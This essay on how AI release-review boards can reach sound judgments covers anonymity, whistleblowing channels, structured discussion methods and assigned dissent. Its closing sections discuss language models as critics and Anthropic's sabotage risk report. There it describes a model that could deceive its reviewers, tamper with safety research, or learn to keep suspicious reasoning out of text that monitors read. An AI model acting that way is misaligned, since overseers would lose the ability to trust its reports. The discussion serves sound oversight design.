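The second design looks best for first judgments and votes on an advisory board, though no experiment has tested it on a release board. It hides authors from the people with the most power over them and gives authors an informed audience whose views they may not know.

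Chief executives often sit on the board of directors, so the signed record should go to a group without executives. At OpenAI this could be the directors' Safety and Security Committee, if no executive belongs to it, and at Anthropic it could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chief executive would get all the estimates and reasons without names, and would still see, for example, that one member put the risk at 30% and why. If the chief executive needs to know whether that member is a specialist, the secretary can ask the member for permission to disclose it.

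A board that decides should be more accountable than one that only advises, because its votes settle the matter. Its members should sign their final votes, at least for the directors to see, even if they shared their first judgments with each other anonymously. Hiding votes makes no sense when two officers make the decision, since each can work out the other's vote from the result.

A secret vote can also show the chair that the discussion was not open. If nobody objects aloud but three of seven members then vote secretly to hold the model, the board should reopen the discussion before sending any recommendation.

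Disclosure to the public is the easiest to delay. In 2014 the Federal Reserve published both minutes and transcripts, the Bank of England published minutes only, and the European Central Bank published neither. A company could similarly publish the range of estimates and the main reasons soon after a release, and withhold the names attached to them for years or permanently.

### Channels for reporting broken rules

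Companies have developed the fourth kind of anonymity furthest. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) provides an Integrity Line, run by the company's Compliance team, through which staff can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. OpenAI promises that it can't use the line's technical data to identify staff who use it.

OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. Intentional violations of safety policy count as misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, assign an investigator, and give an update within 30 days unless circumstances are exceptional. A worry about weak safeguards or a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* can instead count as an "AI Safety Concern". Compliance then consults specialists and may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the SAG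 or the directors' Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

A reporter often can't tell whether a breach was intentional, so the difference between the two routes may depend on a fact that only an investigation could establish. A SAG member's complaint about the SAG's own review could also go back to the SAG, so the directors' committee would be a better recipient.

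OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to criticise poor work, but a manager could use the exclusion to punish someone with a bad performance review, and the employee would have to show that the criticism wasn't honest.

Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list three reporting routes for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the current policy, staff can choose who receives a report about a violation, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings, protect the reporter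 from retaliation, and update the directors every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic's published policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, who approves releases together with the RSO. The reporting channel also covers only breaches of the policy, so a reviewer who thinks the two officers followed every step but judged the risk badly cannot use it to raise that concern.

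Outside evaluations rate OpenAI and Anthropic higher for letting people report than for what happens afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7 overall. Both scored 10 for anonymous two-way reporting and 0 for monitoring whether reporters later suffered retaliation. For investigations, OpenAI scored 2 and Anthropic 1. These scores predate both companies' current policies, and OpenAI has since added deadlines and a check on some reporters 30 to 45 days after a case closes.

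The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) assessed that revision in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI had discussed those recommendations with OpenAI, so it was partly assessing the response to its own advice. It found no right of appeal and could not tell how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers and executives. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier arrangement, in which reports went through the legal team that would also defend the company. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates to people who report concerns and quarterly reports to directors. AIWI found no written commitment to either, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

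Neither evaluation shows whether the channels work. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor its own system but gave no details of what the company measures. According to the same article, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. But most people report internally first, including 75% of those whose cases succeeded in 2021, so the 95% figure is weaker evidence against internal channels than it may seem. The two figures also cover different groups, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of retaliation. Companies could publish the number of reports they receive, the share that are anonymous and the share they substantiate, which would give nervous employees better evidence for deciding whether to report.

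## Structured discussion: the nominal group technique and its rivals

Private estimates, simultaneous votes and unsigned forms stop board members from copying one another, but members usually have to talk or write to each other to learn new facts. Discussion is valuable to a safety review board mainly because members can pool facts that only one or two of them hold. In experiments, groups often fail to do this.

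### Why groups miss what one member knows

Psychologists study this failure with hidden profiles, tasks in which group members can find the right answer only by pooling their facts. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the classic experiment, in which groups of four university students chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each.

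In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good points, and no two members read the same two. Together, the members of each of these groups still had all eight. The experimenters had warned everyone that colleagues might have different information.

| | Members read everything | Members each read a part |
|---|---|---|
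| Individuals who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 21–25% |
| Individuals who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 17–20% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% of 18 | 18% of 38 |

Discussion should have led the groups with split information to choose A, but support for A fell slightly. Only seven of those groups chose A, and each happened to include at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

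Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose each member raises any given fact they know with probability p. The chance that someone in a group of n raises a fact they all know is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, but for a fact that only one person knows it is just p. For a board of seven:

| Chance that a member raises a fact they know | Fact known to all seven | Fact known to one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 10% |
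| 20% | 79% | 20% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

Stasser and Titus add that people mostly raise facts that support the option they already prefer, so discussion tends to strengthen the view most members started with.

A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member held. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found the same in three-person groups choosing which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members spent more of the discussion on facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality.

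These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for a board, because the researchers split the facts so that most people would start with the wrong impression. Board members also know one another, which may help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a mystery to solve and found that groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when the critical clues were not given to everyone.

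On the other hand, a release decision has no provable answer, so board members can only make a judgment. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students who thought they could only make a judgment about a murder were worse at finding the culprit than students who believed their clues were sufficient to solve it.

Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly even after sharing every fact, because members judge new facts in light of the preference they arrived with. This is an objection to private first judgments, which ask members to take a position before they have heard everything. A board can reduce the problem by collecting facts before it collects estimates. A day before the forms are due, the secretary could ask each member, "What do you know about this model that isn't in the file?" and send the answers to everyone.

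### How the specialist's result could go unheard

Suppose the seven reviewers in the invented case skip the forms and hold an ordinary one-hour meeting. The chair goes through the file in order, but the file doesn't include the late test result behind the biosecurity specialist's estimate of 30%. The specialist assumes the testers have told the others about it. After 40 minutes the specialist mentions that "some of last week's biology tests looked worse". Nobody else has seen those tests, so nobody can confirm or add to the remark, and the conversation returns to the filters' 97% catch rate, which all seven have read about.

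The specialist did speak up here, since people are usually willing to mention facts that support their own view. But the remark was too short and vague to change anyone's estimate. A long file makes it more likely that a remark will have no effect. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists information overload and biased memory among the reasons groups fail at hidden profiles. Members who have read 200 pages may not remember one spoken sentence an hour later, especially if it contradicts what they already think.

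### The nominal group technique, step by step

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven described the nominal group technique (NGT) in 1971 as a way for organisations to identify problems and plan programmes. They called the group "nominal" because its members spend part of the meeting working side by side without interacting. Versions differ in detail, but a typical session goes like this:

1. A facilitator reads out a question, and members write down their answers in silence.
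2. Each member in turn reads out one answer, which the facilitator adds to a list that everyone can see. They keep going round until nobody has anything new, and nobody comments yet.
3. The group goes through the list one item at a time, asking what each item means and what supports it.
4. Each member privately ranks the items that seem most important.
5. The facilitator adds up the rankings. Some groups then discuss the result and vote again.

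The seven reviewers could use the question "What could make the safeguards fail seriously within six months?" The silent writing gives the specialist time to turn a vague worry into a sentence, such as "In a test that finished on Monday, the filters let through 6 of 20 dangerous biology requests." The specialist reads this out in the first round, before the chair, who goes last, and it is added to the list that everyone can see. When the group discusses it in step 3, the alignment lead asks whether the testers used the final version of the filters, and the specialist confirms that they did.

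The ranking step works less well for a release decision. Suppose members give five points to their top concern, four to the next and so on. The specialist and the outside adviser each give the late result five points, and the alignment lead gives it four. The other four members don't feel able to judge biology, so they leave the result off their lists, and it gets 14 points. Everyone understands the worry that the testers wrote every request in English, and all seven give it three points, for a total of 21. The language problem ranks above the late result, even though the latter is stronger evidence that the safeguards will fail.

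A ranking helps the board choose which tests to run next, but it does not produce a probability. Members should therefore write a second private estimate after step 3, whether or not they also rank the items.

*The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* (Burton, 1987) also reports that even slight negativity can significantly influence the vote. If the product lead sighs that "we've been over this one before", the item may lose points it deserved. The facilitator should limit step 3 to questions and answers, and should not be the chair.

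### Delphi, estimate-talk-estimate and IDEA

The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed from the late 1940s, eliminates the meeting. A facilitator collects anonymous estimates with reasons, sends everyone a summary and asks for new estimates. After two or more rounds, the facilitator takes the average or median of the final answers. The specialist's late result would reach all the members in writing, with no senior colleague there to dismiss it. But a member who didn't understand it would have to wait until the next round for an explanation. The method also depends heavily on the facilitator, who is responsible for passing on important information, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out. If a hurried facilitator shortens the late result to "concerns about biology", the board is no better off than in the ordinary meeting.

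Estimate-talk-estimate is the simplest of these formats. Members write a private estimate, discuss the question freely and then write another. They don't make a list or take turns, so facts that everyone knows can still dominate the discussion. Researchers sometimes call this format NGT, which makes comparisons between studies harder to interpret.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines a private first estimate with Delphi's anonymous feedback and a discussion. It grew out of work for the Australian government on biosecurity, which there mostly means keeping out pests and diseases. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. Experts first estimate privately. They then see a chart of the whole group's anonymous estimates and discuss the differences, in a meeting or in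 writing. Finally, they estimate again in private, and an analyst averages the results. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and test people's reasoning, not to reach a consensus.

IDEA also asks for a range. For a probability, experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and only then their best guess, so that the best guess doesn't anchor the range. For a quantity, they also state how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Since one person may be 60% confident and another 90%, the analyst converts every range to the same level, usually 80%:

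lower bound at 80% = best guess − (best guess − stated lower bound) × (80 ÷ stated confidence)

The upper bound works the same way in the other direction. Suppose the security lead expects outside testers to find five ways past the filters in the first month, and is 60% confident that the number will be between 2 and 12. At 80% confidence, the lower bound is 5 − (3 × 1.33), or 1, and the upper bound is 5 + (7 × 1.33), or about 14. Members see the adjusted range and can correct it if it doesn't match what they believe.

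| Format | Written before discussion | How members communicate | What the group ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | Nothing | Freely | Whatever the group agrees |
| NGT | A list of ideas or facts | In turn, then item by item | Combined private rankings |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | An estimate | Freely | Average of second estimates |
| Delphi | An estimate with reasons | Through anonymous summaries | Average or median of final estimates |
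| IDEA | An estimate with a range | In a meeting or in writing, after seeing anonymous estimates | Average of second estimates |

### More ideas or better estimates?

Some studies of these formats count the ideas a group produces, and others measure how close its estimates come to a known answer. A format can help a group produce more ideas without changing the accuracy of its estimates.

The best-known evidence for NGT is a 1974 study in which Van de Ven and Delbecq had 60 groups of seven write a job description for student dormitory counsellors and counted the distinct ideas each group produced. The NGT groups produced slightly more ideas than the Delphi groups, and both produced far more than ordinary meetings. Members of the NGT groups were also the most satisfied. The idea counts are encouraging for a board that wants a complete list of ways a model could cause harm, but a longer list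 doesn't show that the board will judge the risk better.

In 1973, Gustafson and colleagues tested the accuracy of group methods by asking people to estimate probabilities with known answers, such as how likely it was that a person of a certain height or weight was male. Groups that used estimate-talk-estimate were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups and Delphi groups. After Delphi feedback, people's second estimates were no better than their first and sometimes worse.

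Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), was more favorable to Delphi. Delphi beat ordinary discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It beat a plain average of separate individuals' estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured formats, and some of Delphi's wins came from studies that measured something other than accuracy. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) removed two studies that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which left Delphi with three wins, one loss and two ties against ordinary discussion.

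Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 227 students in 44 groups, most of which had four to six members. Each group used one of four formats to answer ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000. The format they called NGT was estimate-talk-estimate.

| Format | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| NGT (estimate-talk-estimate) | 5.92 |
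| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

Before the experiment, eight experts predicted that Delphi would come first and ordinary meetings last, though they expected prediction markets to beat NGT. The overall differences were small enough to be due to chance. Delphi was the only format that did significantly better than averaging the estimates people had made before they interacted. The students liked NGT best on seven of eight measures, including how free they felt to participate and how effective they thought the process was.

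This experiment was a hard test for structured discussion because the students had no special knowledge to share and no boss in the room, so ordinary meetings had few chances to go wrong. Graefe and Armstrong would expect structure to help much more when people hold different facts and some outrank others. Those conditions describe a release board well, and the expectation is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it.

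*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed recent trial of IDEA on real forecasts. The researchers put 76 people, mostly marine scientists, into eight groups and asked them to predict conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They later checked 13 of the predictions against monitoring data. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate. The groups' averages improved less, moving closer to the truth only about half the time when they changed. The groups' ranges did include the true value more often (77% of the time, up from 69%, against a target of 80%).

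The study had no control group, so some people might have improved simply because they had a second try. But participants' comments show one way the discussion helped. One had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, realised the mistake after looking at the data again, and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording. A board that must estimate the chance of "serious failure" could easily have the same problem, and a single number on a form would not reveal it.

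The trial also found that groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 remaining participants combined, which is somewhat reassuring for small boards. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. This is another reason not to let the most senior person's estimate stand in for the group's.

Since then, researchers have used IDEA to predict which published findings other scientists will be able to reproduce. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the predictions were accurate, though it comes from people who helped develop the protocol. A company choosing between IDEA and a well-run ordinary meeting would learn more from direct comparisons of the two.

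### Would a prediction market do better?

A prediction market lets people bet on a future event. A contract might pay $1 if outside testers break a model's filters within a month, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, the implied chance of a break is roughly 30%. Traders are anonymous, can update their bets at any time and have a financial reason to reveal what they know.

Prediction markets have a mixed record against the other formats. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasts. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* says IDEA performed well against markets in early studies. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, markets did significantly worse than ordinary meetings on three of the ten questions and never significantly better. The students also found markets the most difficult format and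 the least satisfying.

Traders in the experiment could not explain their bets, and Graefe and Armstrong suspect that this hurt the markets' accuracy. The lack of explanation would be a serious weakness for a board. If the biosecurity specialist bought contracts on a failure, the price would rise, but nobody would learn about the late result. With only seven traders, colleagues might also guess who was buying.

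Betting on a release has further problems. If the board holds back the model, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm, so the company would have to cancel the bets. Employees who had bet on a serious failure would profit from one, a bad incentive for people responsible for preventing it. A market is better suited to questions that will soon be settled whatever the board decides, such as whether testers will break a new filter by Friday. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) describe Delphi as relatively simple and cheap and suitable for almost any estimate, which makes it the more practical choice if a board wants anonymity.

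### Grant panels that agreed only with themselves

Members usually agree more after a discussion, but research on grant applications gives good reason to doubt that this means they have found the right answer. For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of medical research. The scientists were divided into four panels, which scored applications from a shared pool of 25 that the NIH had recently reviewed.

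The panels followed the NIH's usual process. Three reviewers read each application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the rest of the panel scored the application privately.

Pier and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

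| Stage | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Reviewers' scores after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel's final scores | 0.665 | −0.052 |

After discussion, the reviewers within each panel came to agree, but the panels agreed with one another no better than chance. If discussion had helped reviewers judge an application's true quality, the panels should have moved closer together.

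One application shows how this happened. Reviewers on two panels gave it an average score of 3.0 before discussion, and one panel still gave it 3.0 at the end. On the other, the three reviewers each announced a 4, and the chair remarked that this was "a very high score" for an application with such serious problems. One reviewer immediately changed to 5 and the other two followed, so the application finished at 5.0. The chair's remark changed what the reviewers thought a 4 meant without adding any new facts.

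Pier and colleagues counted 71 occasions on which panel members explained or challenged a score in this way, which took about half an hour in total across all four meetings. Each panel seems to have worked out its own understanding of the scale. Similarly, after several reviews together, members of a safety board might apply a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" consistently but mean something different by it than another equally qualified group would.

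The study has limits. Only 12 applications went to more than one panel for discussion, and the widening gap between the panels' average scores just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The NIH's rules also produce some of the agreement within panels, because members who want to score outside the three reviewers' range are expected to say so. But an earlier Finnish study, in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, also found that discussion did not make panels' scores more reliable.

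Other funders' records show different results. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grants, both before and after they discussed each proposal. The generally high quality of those proposals may partly explain the difference. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion changes the funding decision for only 10–13% of proposals. In most cases, then, discussion may do little harm or good. A release board should worry most about close cases, where a chance remark could decide the outcome.

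### What a board can learn from its own agreement

A single board can see only agreement among its own members, the kind that rose in the grant study. It has no second panel to compare itself with, so its members can feel equally sure whether they pooled everyone's facts or followed the chair's remark.

Members' written reasons for changing their estimates help somewhat if they are specific. If four members move to 8% and write "persuaded by the discussion", the chair should ask what persuaded them. Members can also agree because they have settled on a new meaning for the question. To guard against this, the secretary can print the definition of serious failure above the box for the second estimate.

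The board can also create its own second panel by splitting up. After everyone has received the same facts, the seven members could form groups of four and three, discuss the model separately and write their second estimates before they meet again. If the two groups average 18% and 20%, the board has better support for its answer than if all seven had reached 19% in one discussion. If they average 6% and 21%, members have learned that the answer depends on who takes part in the discussion, and they can look for the argument or fact that one group missed. A gap of a few points means little with groups this small, and both groups share the company's blind spots. But splitting up takes almost no extra effort, as long as each group can call on the specialists with questions.

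### How much staff time each format needs

Researchers often run these methods more slowly than any release schedule would allow. Hemming and colleagues advise two weeks to four months of preparation for IDEA, then two to six weeks to collect the estimates. The reef trial took five weeks by email, though the team thought a two-day workshop could have been enough. A release board has a much smaller task, because the file already exists and the members already work together.

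The table gives rough estimates, not measurements from any company, for a board of seven answering one main question and a few smaller ones. The estimates exclude the time members spend reading the file, which is the same for every format.

| Format | Members' time | Organiser's time | Total | Working days from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | 90 minutes each | 1 hour | 12 hours | 1 |
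| NGT | 90 minutes each | 3–4 hours | 14 hours | 1 |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | About 2 hours each | 3 hours | 17 hours | 2 |
| Delphi, three rounds | 1¾ hours each | 9 hours | 21 hours | 3–6 |
| IDEA, shortened | About 3 hours each | 8 hours | 29 hours | 2–4 |
| Prediction market | 3½ hours each over two weeks | 8 hours | 33 hours | 10 or more |

Even the slowest format uses less staff time than one person's working week, which is little compared with the weeks of testing before a major release. The number of days it takes matters more than the hours of work. Delphi is slow mainly because no round can end until the last person replies. It can go much faster if all the members are online at the same time. Graefe and Armstrong's students finished two rounds on ten questions within an hour, though they had no technical file to consult and software wrote the summaries.

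For most boards with only a few days, estimate-talk-estimate is probably the best use of time, with NGT's round of listing facts at the start of the discussion. This would add about 20 minutes to the meeting and make the board much less likely to miss a fact like the specialist's late result. A board whose members are afraid of the chair could replace the open discussion with two quick rounds of Delphi. If staff are still finishing tests the night before the meeting, the board should postpone it, because members can't raise a result they haven't had time to read, whatever the format.

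## Assigned dissent and independent critique

Private forms and structured discussion help a board find the doubts its members already have, but there may be few if nearly everyone leans towards release. A company can then use assigned dissent, in which a person or team must argue against the proposed decision. Unlike an authentic dissenter, who thinks the decision is wrong, an assigned dissenter may argue well without believing their own case.

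### Four ways to organise opposition

In the invented case, five of the seven reviewers put the chance of serious failure at 8% or lower. Their board could test that optimism in four ways:

- The chair makes the policy lead a devil's advocate, who argues for holding the model throughout the meeting.
- Two teams prepare opposite cases, one for release and one for a hold, starting from different assumptions about what attackers will try. The board hears both and decides which assumptions it believes. Researchers call this dialectical inquiry.
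- The board holds a premortem, in which members imagine that the company released the model and its safeguards failed, and each member writes down why.
- A separate team that had no part in drafting the recommendation studies the same evidence and writes its own critique.

The first three need little preparation, but they rely on people already on the board, so they can't uncover a fact that none of those people knows. A separate team needs days or weeks of skilled work, but it can request records, question the testers and check the numbers.

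### Devil's advocates and opposing teams

In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), small groups of business students analysed a company's problems. Some groups used a devil's advocate, some used dialectical inquiry, and the rest tried to reach a consensus. The first two methods led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions.

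The students in the consensus groups were happier, though, and they accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to keep working together. A safety review board meets many times, so it should rotate the role of devil's advocate so that the same member isn't always the one objecting. Because a business case has no known solution, the experiment relied on ratings of the groups' answers, and it can't show that the better-rated decisions would have turned out better.

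Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) pooled the existing experiments. Devil's advocacy worked better than giving decision-makers an expert's recommendation, which is roughly what happens when a board receives a staff recommendation and nobody challenges it. Neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry was clearly better than the other. A board with little time can therefore use devil's advocacy, which requires one person to prepare instead of two teams.

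Those experiments compared assigned opposition with no opposition. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) instead compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to agree with the assigned argument, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three, including the devil's advocate who believed the argument but had been assigned to make it.

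In a related experiment that year (*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*), Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. If board members react the same way, they could leave the meeting more confident in a bad decision because they feel they have heard the other side.

A sincere objection also deserves more weight than an assigned one because it is evidence even before the board considers the reasons for it. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and that the outside adviser objects to 60% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. If the adviser objects, the chance rises to 25% (0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.18)). A devil's advocate objects to every model, so the objection alone leaves the chance at 10%, and the board can learn only from the arguments.

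The board should therefore look for someone with real doubts, whom the private first judgments make easy to find, before it assigns anyone to pretend. In the invented case, the secretary could privately ask the biosecurity specialist or the outside adviser, who gave the highest estimates, to argue for a hold. If they would rather stay anonymous, or if all seven estimates are low, a devil's advocate is a reasonable substitute. The advocate should get the file early and have permission to question the testers, because the role contributes only arguments.

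### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. In a release review, the chair might say, "It is six months after launch, and someone has used the model to cause serious harm." Members spend a few minutes writing down how it happened, then read out their reasons in turn, as in the nominal group technique. Because everyone has been given the same task, a member can name a weakness in a colleague's safeguard without looking disloyal.

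Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, citing Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's *Back to the Future* (1989). That overstates the finding, because the experiments measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. A premortem both places the event in the past and treats it as certain, and the experiments tested these separately. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the outcome was certain, whether it was in the past or the future. The chair therefore doesn't need to ask members to imagine a future date, but should say "the safeguards failed" rather than "the safeguards might fail".

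Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, tested the premortem on 178 students who read a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it, such as listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if a group is too sure of itself, but it does not show that the students found the plan's real weaknesses. A method that lowers everyone's confidence would also lower it when the plan is good.

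Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, as Carroll found in 1978 with people who had imagined a particular candidate winning the 1976 US presidential election. A board that writes its second estimates straight after a premortem may therefore overestimate the risk. To balance this, it could also imagine that it delayed the model's release and the delay proved unnecessary. A better use of the premortem's list of failures is to sort it into those staff have already tested for and those nobody has. If three members independently write that attackers worked in a language other than English, and nobody has tested for that, the board can have the test run before it estimates anything.

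### Language models as critics

A language model can play devil's advocate at almost no cost and without the career risk a person might face. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model in this role with groups that were also receiving recommendations from a separate AI system. There was some evidence that groups got better at judging when to rely on that system when the devil's advocate argued against its recommendation. Participants did not report a much higher workload with the devil's advocate.

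*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined groups whose members differed in rank. Its 48 participants worked in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member. Every group made decisions with and without a model that raised counterarguments. Participants were more satisfied with the process and the result when the model took part, especially those in the minority. However, they held their ranks only during the experiment, and the business-school experiment showed that satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy.

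Models can also find errors that people miss. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticism to that of human contractors 63% of the time. It also reported errors that did not exist, though people working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone. Models have improved a great deal since, but a release board would still need someone to check each objection, because the board can overlook two important objections in a list of 40 plausible ones.

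Using the model under review, or a closely related one, as a critic raises a harder problem. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models could often distinguish their own writing from text written by others and rated it more highly, and that the better a model recognised its own writing, the stronger its preference. A model that helps to judge its successor may have a similar bias, since developers often train the two on much of the same data. Even without this bias, the two models could miss the same problems.

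The more serious worry is that a model reviewing its own safety might deceive the board. Anthropic's 2025 analysis of sabotage by its models lists nine routes to catastrophe, including a model tampering with safety research (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). A model's critique of its own safety is safety research, so the model could tamper with that too. If the board can't rule out that the model has hidden aims, it can't treat the model's approval as evidence that the model has none. This also applies to the review that Claude contributed to Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*.

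An objection from the model under review is still useful if people can check it. A board could ask the model to find gaps in the file. The board would then investigate the gaps that look real and ignore any overall verdict from the model. For a second opinion, a model from another developer would be better, if the company can run it on its own computers and keep the file confidential. Neither model should have a vote or replace the separate human team.

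### Two critiques of Anthropic's pilot report

The fullest public record of a company inviting criticism of its own safety argument dates from October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is about whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions on its own that could later contribute to a catastrophe. The 60-page report, which took Anthropic about six months, concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team critiqued the report before publication, as did METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had no financial relationship with Anthropic.

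The internal team had access to all the information the drafters had. According to Bowman, it checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. METR did the same, but had doubts about different parts of the argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in enough detail for another company to copy. METR received a draft on August 20, including the passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public, and could question staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its analysis depended on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers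 and let METR contact them and other employees privately.

This check is clever because a company can mislead a reviewer without anyone lying if the person who fills in the checklist has outdated information. But METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, so the fact that it found no substantial inconsistency is weak reassurance.

METR's follow-up questions achieved more. Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it might teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only the finished report could not have found this evidence.

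An early version of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version raises 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two. It thought the report was overconfident in places about how well Anthropic would notice a model with dangerous goals, but judged that this did not change the conclusion.

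Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. They listed some possible improvements in an appendix and said the exercise had already led Anthropic to change how it trains models. Publishing the disagreement was the right choice, because if critics and drafters must agree before anything appears, the more patient side can get its way by holding out.

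The two critiques were less independent than they look. METR received a draft of the internal team's review soon after it began its own, so the internal team's choice of problems may have influenced where METR looked. The draft may also have saved METR weeks of work. A company could get an independent list of objections and still save the outside reviewers time by withholding the internal critique until they had written that list.

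Neither critique could affect the release of Opus 4, because the model had been on sale since May. Anthropic presented the report as practice for a duty it expected to have later. Six months of drafting and ten weeks of outside review would be too slow for an actual release decision, though Bowman expects later reports to take less time.

### METR's reviews in 2026

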